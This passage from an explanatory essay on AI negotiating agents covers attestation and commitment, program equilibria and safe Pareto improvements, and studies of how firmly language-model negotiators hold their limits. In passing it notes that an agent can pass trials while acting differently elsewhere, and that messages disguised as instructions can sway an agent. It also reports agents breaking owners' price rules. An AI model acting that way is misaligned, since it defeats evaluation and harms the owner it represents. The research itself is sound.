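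For example, B might learn that A runs on a particular company's model and uses an approved negotiation template. If A's owner can fill in any minimum price without changing either fact, B has learned nothing about the commitment. Testing A's program on a set of trial offers has the same weakness, because A's owner can submit a program that behaves as promised in the trials and differently everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the real negotiation from a test.

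### What can B check in an AI negotiator?

A short conventional program is the easiest case to inspect. If its source code rejects every offer that leaves A less than 60 cents, B can read the rule and see that it has no exceptions. But B also needs to know that it is dealing with this program and that nobody will replace the program during the talks.

Albayaydh and Zhao report that version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent protocol introduced signed Agent Cards, which describe an agent's capabilities, to stop impostors. A signed card can assure B that it is talking to A, but it does not show how A will bargain, because the protocol does not specify A's strategy.

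Special hardware can close part of the gap. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside. The hardware can give an outsider cryptographic proof that it is running specific code, a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes versions that can also confirm a language model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. On recent Nvidia chips, this protection slows models by less than 7%. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by observing the timing of memory operations and other side effects. A leak could reveal A's fallback position to B, and a stolen signing key would let someone forge attestations.

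Attestation also doesn't cover what A's owner does outside the sealed area. The owner might shut the agent down and start another with a lower limit, or call B and settle for 50. To make the commitment hold, the owner would have to give up those options too, for instance by signing a contract under which only the attested agent can make a deal before a certain date.

A signed spending mandate has a similar gap. If A's owner signs a statement that the agent may give away at most 40 cents, B can verify from the signature that the owner authorised this limit, but not that the owner won't sign a higher one tomorrow. A payment provider that refused to process anything above 40 cents would be more convincing. If B doesn't know the limit, it still protects the owner from an agent that overspends, but it gives no bargaining advantage. To gain an advantage, the owner has to reveal the limit, which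 is wise only if the limit is also the demand.

The same hardware could help the side that faces an inflexible agent. Schlegel and Sun consider an agent that provably forgets how the negotiation has gone. In their example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a carpet, the seller asks $10,000, and either may be stubborn. Normally each would hold out to convince the other that it is stubborn. Holding out does not work on a buyer that visibly gives up its memory, because on every day the buyer knows only that the talks have not ended. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which such a buyer keeps offering $4,000 and the seller gives in. Forgetting is therefore also a form of commitment, and if both sides adopted it, they might never reach a deal.

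Even if attestation proves that A is running a known language model with the prompt "Never accept less than 60 cents", A might still accept less. A conventional program would enforce that rule, but a language model computes probabilities for its next words from both the prompt and B's messages. The software then usually picks among likely words at random, so the same prompt and offer can lead to a refusal in one run and an acceptance in another. A long argument or a message disguised as an instruction might also change the answer. Different models may also follow the same prompt differently, as the two in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction did.

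If B knows the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, B knows which model A is using. If the weights are public, B can run the same model with the same prompt and bargain against the copy. If B does this 300 times and the copy never accepts less than 60 cents, B can be 95% confident that the copy gives in less than 1% of the time, but only in conversations like those B tried. Nobody can test every possible conversation, and B has good reason to search for an unusual one in which the copy accepts less.

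B may not need certainty, however. By the test at the start of this section, a prompt that held in seven negotiations out of ten would be reliable enough to support a demand for 60 cents but not 80. An owner who wants more than that should take the decision away from the language model. The model could conduct the conversation while a short attested program signed only deals that gave A at least 60 cents. B could then read the program and ignore what the model said about its limits.

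## What can agents do with commitments that depend on each other's code?

A program that signs only deals worth at least 60 cents to A makes the same demand of everyone. If B's owner can count on such programs being readable, the owner can write a program that reads A's and bases its demand on what it finds. This is a conditional commitment. Shops make a simple one when they promise to match any competitor's price.

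### A game played by programs

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) set out the standard model. In a program game, all owners submit their programs at the same time. Each program receives the text of the others and computes a move, which may be random. The programs form a program equilibrium if no owner could gain by changing only their own program.

Tennenholtz's main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two owners decide whether to share disk space. Each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual sharing to mutual withholding. Suppose both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise, withhold". Both owners then share, and an owner who submitted anything else would lose access to the other's disk space. This works in a single encounter between strangers because a program is both a set of instructions and a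 file that another program can read.

For the dollar, let each program output a demand. If the two demands total a dollar or less, each owner gets what its program demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Here are three programs:

```
HARD
  demand 0.60

YIELD
  if the other program is "demand x", with x a fixed number:
      demand 1 - x
  else:
      demand 0.50

FAIR
  if the other program is "demand x", with x fixed and at most 0.50:
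      demand 1 - x
  else:
      demand 0.50
```

HARD is the familiar hard-coded agent. YIELD takes whatever a fixed demand leaves. FAIR does so only if at least half is left, and it meets any greedier demand with a demand for 50 cents, which causes an impasse. The payoffs in cents, with the row program's owner first, are:

| | HARD | YIELD | FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HARD** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |
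| **YIELD** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **FAIR** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

An owner who expects to meet YIELD should submit HARD and collect 60 cents. HARD earns nothing against FAIR, and no program can earn more than 50 cents against it, because FAIR never demands less than half. Two copies of FAIR are therefore a program equilibrium, and hard-coding a demand gives no advantage there. HARD against YIELD is not an equilibrium, because YIELD gives way to any fixed demand and HARD's owner would gain by demanding 90 cents instead. It would be an equilibrium if these were the only programs available.

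Hard-coding can lose its advantage when only some counterparts run FAIR. If a share φ run FAIR and the rest run YIELD, HARD earns 60(1 − φ) on average, which is less than 50 once more than one counterpart in six runs FAIR. A fixed demand for 90 cents becomes unprofitable only when 44% run FAIR.

FAIR costs its owner money when greedy programs are already in use. If 20% of counterparts run HARD and their owners never revise it, YIELD averages 48 cents and FAIR only 40. FAIR's owner could reduce this loss with the random refusals discussed earlier. Accepting a demand for 60 cents with a probability just below five in six raises FAIR's average to 46.7 cents. But HARD then earns nearly 50 cents from each FAIR program and 60 from each YIELD, so it stays profitable until almost everybody refuses in this way.

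A program that always demanded 50 cents would do as well as FAIR in the table. Reading the other program helps only when the demands vary. For example, FAIR can take 60 cents against a program that demands 40.

### Almost any split can be an equilibrium

The same technique can support very uneven splits. Suppose A and B both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, demand 73 cents when playing for A and 27 when playing for B. Otherwise, demand the whole dollar." B gets only 27 cents, but would get nothing by submitting any other program, because A's program would then demand the whole dollar. A would also get nothing by switching, and the same argument works for any other split.

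Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the dollar game, it is zero.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, went further. Their players choose commitment devices, which can be anything that picks its owner's move based on the other player's device, such as a program, a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, such as dividing a dollar into whole cents, they construct a single set of devices whose equilibria yield every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its threat point. Each player can also choose not to commit and play the original game as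 it stands.

The commitment devices respond to each other rather than to the resulting moves, which avoids commitments that are impossible to satisfy together. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. A device that responds to the competitor's advertisement instead of its price can always set a price.

Their theorem also covers payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices, which Tennenholtz's does not. This matters when the prize is indivisible. Suppose the prize is an exclusive contract worth a dollar, and an agent gets it only if it insists and the other yields. If both choose independently and with the same probabilities, they can average at most 25 cents each, because at least half the time they both insist or both yield. Kalai and colleagues suggest that each side instead submit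 a sealed number, 1 or 2, along with an agreement that A gets the contract if the numbers match and B gets it if they differ. By picking at random, each side guarantees itself an even chance whatever the other does, so both average 50 cents.

The theorem shows that commitments can enforce any efficient division, so it can't predict which one the agents will reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that agents need a high degree of coordination to choose among so many equilibria. They imagine a property office with a large pile of contracts, where the sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect that the two would usually manage this by talking first. But with a dollar to divide, every contract that is better for A is worse for B, so discussing which one to sign repeats the original negotiation. Agents that can read each other's code therefore still have to bargain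 over which programs to submit.

### Two fair programs that cannot agree

Suppose B has spent 20 cents preparing the deal. A's owner thinks B should bear that cost and writes a program that never accepts less than half the dollar. B's owner thinks B should first recover the 20 cents and then split the remaining 80 evenly, so B's program never accepts less than 60 cents. Both programs are versions of FAIR, written to refuse greedy demands, but together they demand $1.10, so both owners get nothing.

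Better inspection would not help, because each program already reads the other's code perfectly. A's program has to treat a demand for 60 cents as greedy, or HARD could exploit it. To make an exception for owners with expenses, A's program would need a way to check the expenses and a rule for which ones count, and B's program would have to use the same rule.

Programs can also fail to agree because their owners guess wrongly about each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for owners who prefer different times. Each owner expects the other to submit a program that insists on the other's preferred time but yields to any program that cannot yield. The best reply is a program that cannot yield, so both owners submit one and the meeting never happens.

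DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse such cases using subjective equilibrium, in which each program is the best choice given its owner's beliefs, which may be false. In the dollar game, HARD is the best of the three programs if an owner is more than 80% sure that the other program is YIELD and expects HARD otherwise. If both owners are 90% sure of meeting YIELD, both submit HARD and lose the dollar.

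### How one program reads another

FAIR and YIELD recognise a fixed demand only if it is written in one line. Real negotiating programs are much longer, so a program that makes a conditional commitment needs a more general way to determine what the other program will do.

Comparing the text is the simplest method, but it is very fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two slightly different versions of a program that cooperates only with exact copies will refuse to cooperate with each other. In the 73–27 program above, one extra space would cost both owners the dollar. Text matching might work for customers of one supplier who all run the same version, but it would hardly work for companies that built their negotiators separately.

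Another method is to run the other program and see what it does. But if each program has to run the other before it can decide, neither will ever finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by giving the program a small chance of acting without running the other. A version for splitting a dollar would demand 50 cents with probability 1%. Otherwise it would simulate the other program negotiating with it and demand whatever that program left, but never less than 50 cents. When two copies meet, each starts a chain of simulations inside simulations, about 100 deep on average. The innermost one demands 50 cents, so the one above it demands the remaining 50, and so on up to the real negotiation.

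Simulation treats two programs alike if they behave alike, and it works even on a language model that nobody can interpret. But it fails if the other program can recognise a test, as do the trial offers discussed earlier. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation cannot support every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers. That limit concerns more complicated games, since the program just described supports an even split.

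A program could also search for a mathematical proof that the other program will demand no more than half, and demand 50 cents if it finds one. Cooper and colleagues describe such programs that cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but they warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible. Proof is therefore more practical for the short signing program described earlier than for a language model.

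### Before and after the programs are known

In a program game, both owners submit a complete program at the same time. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops this assumption and divides events into those before and after a time T, the first moment when both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the agents report their demands and what each will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its announced alternative, such as walking away or starting a fight. A program might, for instance, demand everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise take no less than half.

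Before T, an agent can commit to part of a program and leave the rest open. For example, it might rule out any deal below 50 cents while it works out how to respond to different opponents. It can prepare by thinking or by developing better ways to commit. It can also open or close the channels for learning what the other side has committed to.

Closing a channel can help an agent that can't yet prove what code it is running. Suppose A wants to run FAIR but can't prove that it is doing so until Friday. B might commit to 60 cents on Wednesday, hoping that A will see this and settle for 40. If A can show that it will receive no news of B's commitments before Friday, B has less reason to commit early. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky, because B might also close its channel, and the two could then make incompatible demands. Closing a channel is therefore one way of running the commitment race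 described earlier.

The model still assumes, for convenience, that all commitments are credible, that neither side has private information, and that only two agents interact, so reputation plays no part. But it doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, and DiGiovanni considers leaving out that assumption one of the most important starting points for a good theory of AI bargaining.

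In an equilibrium, each program has to be a best reply to the program the other side submits. Before T, neither agent knows the other's program, and nothing in the model ensures that they guess it correctly. Better reasoning might not help, since the folk theorem allows many equilibria and each side prefers a different one. DiGiovanni leaves the full argument to later work, but the two versions of FAIR above show how capable and well-meaning owners could fail to reach an equilibrium.

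### A fallback for clashing demands

If agents cannot count on submitting compatible programs, they might at least limit the damage from a clash. Each could commit to demanding 60 cents but drop the demand if the other side makes an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, explains why an agent might refuse to do this. If agent B sees that agent A will back down from a clash, B can exploit A by demanding more, so A may prefer to keep its demand unconditional.

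A safe Pareto improvement is meant to avoid this problem. It changes how agents bargain so that no party ends up worse off than it would have under the original way of bargaining, however that would have turned out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for owners who cannot assign probabilities to how their delegates will play. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead. Each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war, so both avoid the fighting without giving up any advantage.

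In a program game, owners can add a renegotiation step to the programs they would have submitted anyway, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the defaults:

```
if the other program has no renegotiation step:
    run my default against it
else:
    run the two defaults against each other
    if their demands clash and both programs name the same fallback:
        take the fallback
    else:
        carry out the defaults' demands
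```

Suppose the fallback is a lottery with a 60% chance of an even split and a 40% chance of nothing. If HARD meets YIELD, they divide the dollar 60–40 as before. If two HARD programs meet, each owner now gets 30 cents on average instead of nothing. For any pair of defaults, the extra step either changes nothing or helps both sides.

The two programs must still name the same fallback, but each might propose one that favours its own side. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list a set of acceptable fallbacks, which may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other.

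They then prove that owners have a reason to include enough fallbacks to guarantee each side at least its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes this guarantee more simply as "no less than their least preferred trade outcome".

In the plain dollar game, this guarantee adds nothing, because A's least preferred efficient outcome gives B the whole dollar and leaves A with zero, the same as an impasse. The guarantee has value if an impasse is worse than complete surrender. If failed talks cost each side 30 cents in legal fees, for example, it raises the worst result from −30 cents to zero. It also helps when the possible deals are limited. If a platform permits only 60–40, 50–50 and 40–60 splits, each side is guaranteed at least 40 cents. Two clashing programs could then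 fall back on a lottery with an 80% chance of an even split, which would lose only 20 cents of the dollar on average.

To see why an owner would agree to this, suppose A adds to its set every fallback that gives B exactly 40 cents and A at least 40. None of these is better for B than accepting A's demand for 60, so adding them gives B no reason to withdraw any fallback that A prefers. If B's owner reasons the same way, both sets contain the outcome where each side gets 40.

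The proof doesn't require the owners to guess correctly which program the other will submit, but it does need several other assumptions:

- Each owner is certain that the other's program will not treat its program worse for having a renegotiation step.
- Each owner is also certain that, if it adds fallbacks of the kind just described, the other program will at most add some of the same ones to its own set.
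- Programs can read each other exactly, and both owners know all the payoffs.
- An owner that expects to do equally well with a larger or a smaller set chooses the larger one.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both sides as the current choice, the selection rule never makes either side worse off.

The guarantee cannot be improved much either. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that even after many rounds of renegotiation, each of which must make both sides better off, the agents can end up barely above the minimum. This happens if each side expects the other to accept almost anything in the last round and therefore gives up as little as possible in every round.

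### Does a softer fallback make agents bolder?

A fallback makes clashes cheaper, and owners who know this may choose bolder programs. The effect can be large. Take a population of HARD and YIELD programs, and suppose each side gets f cents when two HARD programs clash. If a share p of the programs are HARD, then HARD earns 60(1 − p) + fp on average and YIELD earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. The two are equal when

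p = 10/(50 − f).

| Fallback for each side | Programs that are HARD | Meetings that end in a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 20% | 4% | 48 cents |
| 20 cents | 33% | 11% | 47 cents |
| 30 cents | 50% | 25% | 45 cents |
| 40 cents | 100% | 100% | 40 cents |

Each increase in the fallback reduces the loss from a clash but leaves everyone worse off once owners adjust. If the share of HARD programs had stayed at 20%, a fallback of 30 cents would have raised the average from 48 cents to 49.

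The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and compares it to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It argues that an agent should take part in renegotiation only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and it offers two ways to make this precise. One is participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The renegotiation programs above satisfy this condition, because the two defaults run against each other as if neither program had the extra step.

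Foreknowledge independence is harder to satisfy. It requires that an agent's demand not depend on whether the agent expects its counterpart to take part. The population in the table fails this test because expecting a fallback leads more owners to choose HARD, even though every HARD program demands 60 cents from everyone. The Center considers it an open question whether agents would insist on this second condition. If they did, a company would need to show that it set its negotiator's demand without counting on a fallback, and it is hard to see how code alone could prove that.

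Another reply is to make sure the fallback is never better for the other side than giving in completely, so that B can't gain by clashing with A instead of accepting A's demand. But B may also lose nothing by clashing. In the last row of the table, where the fallback is 40 cents, B gets the same whether it clashes with HARD or yields to it, and it can still collect 60 cents from anyone who yields. The Center acknowledges that an opponent has little to lose by being aggressive towards a program that always offers the guaranteed minimum. It thinks attaching conditions to the offer would probably fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

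How much this objection matters depends on why demands clash. The table describes owners who know how often others hold firm and adjust their own programs to match. A fallback is more useful when clashes come from honest disagreements about fairness, mistaken beliefs or old programs that nobody revises, because in those cases adding it doesn't change the demands.

### When opening the code reveals too much

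An agent may also have good reason to keep its code and files closed. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the example of a country with a strong army whose rival thinks it is probably weak and makes a poor offer. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also find a weak point that the rival could attack, so the country keeps them out and the two go to war. With conditional disclosure, it lets them in only if the rival has committed to making a fair offer and leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem showing that, with such commitments, efficient outcomes like this peace can be equilibria even when private information would otherwise prevent them. In the dollar example, A might have an offer from someone else worth 55 cents, recorded in a file that also lists A's customers. A's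 program could open the file only to a program that will give A at least 55 cents and ignore the list. If A could show the offer without the list, ordinary disclosure would be enough.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that making agents reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical. In their scheme, each agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others have proposed and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan is binding only if every agent commits, and otherwise each acts as it likes. Self-interested learning agents trained with this scheme cooperated more than agents trained by several other methods. If A and B were dividing a dollar, the scheme would keep them from binding themselves to incompatible demands. But A could still propose taking 60 cents every time, and B, who sees only the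 proposals, would again have to guess whether A is able to accept less.

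## How firmly do language-model negotiators hold their positions?

If B can see only A's offers, it can at least consider how agents like A usually behave. Researchers have run tens of thousands of negotiations between language models, recording how much the agents first demand, how quickly they concede and whether they keep to their own limits. Most of these agents open with large demands and then concede until they reach a deal.

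### An index of rigidity

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people haggling over a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so the two sides had $10,000 to divide. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

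Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b·tanh(ax − c).

Here y is the offer on turn x. The curve is S-shaped, so it can describe a negotiator who holds still, concedes quickly and then holds still again. The parameter a sets the pace of the concessions, b is half their total size, c sets their timing and d is the price at the centre of the curve. The concession-rigidity index is

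CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T),

where T is the number of rounds. The fast part of the curve lasts 1.32/|a| rounds, so the index is the share of the negotiation that falls outside it. A seller who makes nearly all its concessions within 1.5 rounds of a six-round negotiation scores 0.75, and one who comes down steadily from start to finish scores close to zero.

| | Buyer's index | Seller's index | Median price |
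|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.008 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

Every model scored higher on rigidity as a seller than as a buyer. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more rigid than the human sellers, while GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no rigidity as a buyer. These two scores barely changed when the agents could exchange only numbers (0.71 and 0.04, respectively).

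The prices suggest a different reading, because the "rigid" GPT-4o-mini seller typically sold at $225,000, the worst price it was allowed to accept. The GPT-4.1-mini buyer, with no measured rigidity, typically paid the same amount, which was the best price available to it. The index leaves out b, so a seller that makes its entire concession in one sudden drop counts as rigid. An agent that never moves, like the inflexible agent of the theory, has no definite score, because every value of a fits a flat line equally well.

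The GPT-4.1-mini buyer may have been close to that case. Its offers centred on $225,000, which was also the usual sale price, so it can't have had much left to concede. In a later test, Shah and colleagues describe this model's buyers as rigid by the peak speed of their concessions but fully flexible by the index.

All four models' buyers centred their offers on $225,000, the edge of the bargaining range, while human buyers centred theirs near the middle. Shah and colleagues then varied the alternatives and time available to one or both sides. With a full description of the house, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 and GPT-4.1-nano at $233,800 or more in all six scenarios, so neither model responded much to which side was in the stronger position.

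Some of this may come from the prompts, which gave both strong and weak buyers a target price of $225,000. The models may simply have opened at that target. Removing the description of the house and recent local prices lowered GPT-4.1-mini's median price from between $230,000 and $233,800 to exactly $225,000 in every scenario. These models were between one and a half and two and a half years old by late 2026.

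### High openings and large concessions

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were current in spring 2026, but their developers have since released stronger models. Each model bargained with a copy of itself over cheap groceries. The buyer and seller named prices simultaneously for up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint of their two prices once the buyer's matched or exceeded the seller's.

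Each model played 80 negotiations under each of four conditions, which differed in whether the agents knew each other's limits. If the gap between the two limits is a dollar, the average agent's offers claimed these amounts, in cents:

| Agent | Opening demand | Total concession | Last demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, both sides informed | 88 | 35 | 52 |
| Seller, both sides informed | 88 | 43 | 45 |
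| Buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit | 129 | 65 | 64 |
| Informed seller facing that buyer | 82 | 50 | 32 |
| Seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit | 146 | 83 | 63 |
| Informed buyer facing that seller | 80 | 48 | 31 |

When both sides knew the limits, they opened far apart and settled near the middle. The agents didn't exploit each other's concessions, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model, offering a compromise amounts to surrender. In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, usually within five rounds.

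The other rows contradict the standard prediction that a party who knows the other's limit will capture most of the gain. The uninformed agents often opened by demanding more than a dollar, a price the other side could not accept without a loss. They conceded more than anybody else but still finished ahead, because the informed agents opened lower and also gave ground. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to a commitment to a tough position, though the agents may not have intended it as one. Every model faced only itself, so the pattern needs testing against other opponents.

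B therefore learns little from a high opening about where A will stop. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from a tournament between o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of at most ten rounds. All five models were about a year and a half old by late 2026.

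As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its minimum price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. But o3 conceded fastest among the sellers, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. With a minimum of $100, a seller following those averages would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller, at 43% per round, and closed fewer of the deals that were possible (91.7%, compared with 95.6% for o3).

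The pattern reversed among buyers. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, at 67% per round, and closed the smallest share of deals, 86.4%. It also ended negotiations soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average, so its failures seem to come from giving up early rather than refusing to concede. These figures partly measure how well the models follow advice, because every agent's prompt recommended an aggressive opening followed by shrinking concessions.

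### Selling at a loss and failing to leave

An agent's limit is useful to its owner only if the agent keeps to it. Bergemann and colleagues warn in their introduction that general-purpose models accept losing deals, but their own agents rarely did. Where a profitable deal existed, each model broke its limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. The test was harder for a third of the products, where the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum. Any deal on these products would hurt at least one side, so both should have left without one.

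Buyers almost always left. Sellers failed to leave in 0% of these negotiations for o3 and up to 2.3% for GPT-4.1, but the opponent made a large difference. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%, even though their prompt called the limit a critical rule and required them to check each deal against it. By the test used earlier for certificates, a limit that holds 88.5% of the time would still support a demand for 80 cents, but an opponent as persistent as o3 has reason to keep pushing.

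Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that weaker models agreed to many more deals that lost them money. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier and a retailer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knew whether demand would be high or low. The prompts told both to reject any contract that would lose them money.

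When each model negotiated against itself, the three strongest, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never made a losing deal. GPT-4o-mini pairs made losing deals in 36.2% of negotiations, Qwen2.5-14B pairs in 20% and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs in 2.9%. In 109 of the 138 losing deals, the retailer paid more than it could expect to earn. The retailer had to estimate its sales under uncertain demand, whereas the supplier only had to compare the payment with its costs. Many of these losses therefore look like bad arithmetic rather than surrender under pressure, although Liang and Xu could not separate miscalculation from a failure to apply the rule.

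The strongest models in that study were about a year old by late 2026, as were the newest in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from business-school negotiation exercises. *PieArena* began with 326 models and dropped any that didn't reliably walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. The final set of 13 includes GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The screening shows that some recent models can leave a bad negotiation, but because it removed the models that failed, the benchmark's later results can't show how common that failure is among models in general.

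Another weakness of testing language models against each other is that a soft opponent can make an agent look firm. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with TERMS-Bench, in which every agent faces the same simulated counterparts. The simulator gives each counterpart a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance from conciliatory to aggressive. It also varies whether the counterpart's wording reliably reflects that stance.

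Zhang and colleagues ran 13 agents, including leading models from the major providers, through 1,800 negotiations each. They scored agreement separately for negotiations where a deal was possible and where it was not, since agreeing is a success in the first case and a failure in the second. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained, how accurately they judged the counterpart and how well they obeyed the rules. A high rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of an agent's firmness.

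A low deal rate doesn't show that a model is holding firm. In the simulated freight market of *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026), the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a trading partner only 2.5% of the time. This was because its replies took longer than the 90 seconds allowed on the researchers' single graphics processor, not because it was holding out for a better price.

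### Does training for profit make agents firmer?

Owners want negotiators that earn more, so developers may train them directly for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a numerical reward. The reward was the agent's own profit, or zero if the negotiation failed.

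Training only the buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45 cents of each available dollar when it knew the seller's limit. Training only the seller moved them by 35 or 47 cents the other way, depending on the algorithm. In the second case the average price was above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer was trading at a loss. The trained seller relied mostly on aggressive price offers. When it couldn't send messages, its prices stayed high, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% in the condition where it didn't know the buyer's limit.

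Training one model for profit in both roles against itself made the agents firmer. Prices favoured the seller and fewer negotiations ended in a deal, which lost up to 14 cents of every dollar the two sides could have shared.

Bergemann and colleagues got a different result with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters from the same Qwen3 family. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. This training roughly doubled the agents' share of the gain and made most of them more selective. Against GPT-4.1, the larger model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. They then applied reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent, which raised the deal rate to 99% and returned the agent's share of the gain to about its original level.

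The reward helps explain the reversal. Its profit component was zero whether the agent walked away or accepted a loss, so the agent gained nothing by refusing a bad deal and might earn something by closing. The smaller model's sellers, which had almost stopped accepting losses after imitation training, accepted them again in 4% of the impossible negotiations against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. In the grocery experiment, by contrast, a losing deal reduced the reward. The opponents also differed. The grocery agents trained against a small model that could be pushed past its limit, which makes firmness easier to learn, while GPT-4.1 was probably harder to push.

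### What makes an agent firmer or softer

Liang and Xu varied the model, the role, the messages and the stated cost of delay separately. Nearly 99% of their main negotiations ended in agreement, so the split of the gain is the clearest sign of which side gave way.

Models differed in firmness, but the differences depended on whether they were buying or selling. When each model played itself, buyers received 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max buyers got 91%, but much of that came from soft selling, since Qwen3-Max sellers kept only 27% of the gain against buyers from the other two companies. Gemini 3 Pro split the gain about evenly when it played itself and was the toughest of the three against others, with opening offers that claimed between 82% and 92% of the gain.

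Of two models from the same company, the stronger one held out longer. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, it settled after 2.46 rounds on average and gave the buyer 35% of the gain. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, it settled after 2.03 rounds and gave the buyer 52%.

The prompt also told both agents how much each lost by waiting. In the most unequal pairings, the patient side lost 10% of a deal's value per round and the impatient side 60%. Buyers received 71% of the gain when they were the patient side and 40% when the seller was. In equilibrium they would have received about 91% and 13%. Patience increased a side's share, as the theory predicts, but by less than half the predicted amount.

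Liang and Xu call stated patience the strongest influence on the split, responsible for 90% of the variation that their design explains. But patience, model strength, buyer type and who spoke first together explained only about 15% of all the variation in buyers' shares, so patience accounted for about 14% of the total. An owner can still make an agent bargain harder by describing it as patient, at least when the other side also sees the description, as it did here. When the researchers removed discounting from the prompt, agents bargained for 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4. Asking GPT-5.2 to reason more before each move shortened the bargaining but had no clear effect on the split.

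Removing messages and leaving only numerical offers affected models differently. GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the gain rose from 42% to 51%, while the split shifted towards sellers for the two Gemini 3 models. GPT-5.2 and four other models showed no detectable change. In the grocery experiment, however, removing messages halved the advantage of GPT-5.2 buyers who didn't know the seller's limit. A platform that restricts agents to structured offers will therefore make some of them firmer and others softer.

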